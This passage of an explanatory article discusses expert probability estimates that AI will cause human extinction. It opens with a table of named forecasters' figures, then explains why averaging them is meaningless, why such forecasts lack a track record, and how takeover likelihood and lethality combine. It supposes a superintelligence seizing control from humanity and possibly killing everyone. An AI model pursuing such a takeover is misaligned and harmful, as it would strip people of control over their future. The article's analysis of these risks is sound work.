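|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans die | Within a decade |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | No time given |
| Williams (reportedly) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | No time given |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | No time given |

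Averaging the numbers in this table would be meaningless, because they answer different questions.

Two people can agree on the chance of extinction but disagree about how likely takeover is and how likely it is to be fatal. Someone who thinks takeover is 40% likely and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that it would cause extinction will put extinction by this route at 10%. Someone who thinks takeover is only 10.5% likely but 95% likely to cause extinction will reach about the same figure. A survey that asked only about extinction would not show that the first person expects humanity to survive a takeover and the second doesn't.

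Nobody has a track record at this kind of prediction. We can check a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain by looking at many such days, but humanity has never lost control of a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Survival would also be weak evidence. If one person puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%, survival would be only 1.1 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first. And if people never lose control, nobody will find out who was right about what would have happened if they had.

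Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, went further, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone is hard to test safely, but some of its premises are easier to test. Researchers can check whether training produces persistent goals, and whether an AI that has learned to care about people still does so in unfamiliar situations. The results should move Greenblatt's 85% estimate up or down, though they can't establish an exact figure.

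Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of doom at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". In September he said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. A guess of 10% can still be a sensible way to say that the danger is neither negligible nor certain, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement.

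Greenblatt doubts that his estimate should affect what most people do. He thinks people would lose power over their future whether a takeover had a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, so they should try to prevent a takeover either way. That seems right for someone choosing whether to work on AI safety. It is less convincing for a government facing a superintelligence that is already winning, because the choice between surrendering and fighting to the end would depend heavily on whether people could expect to survive a surrender.
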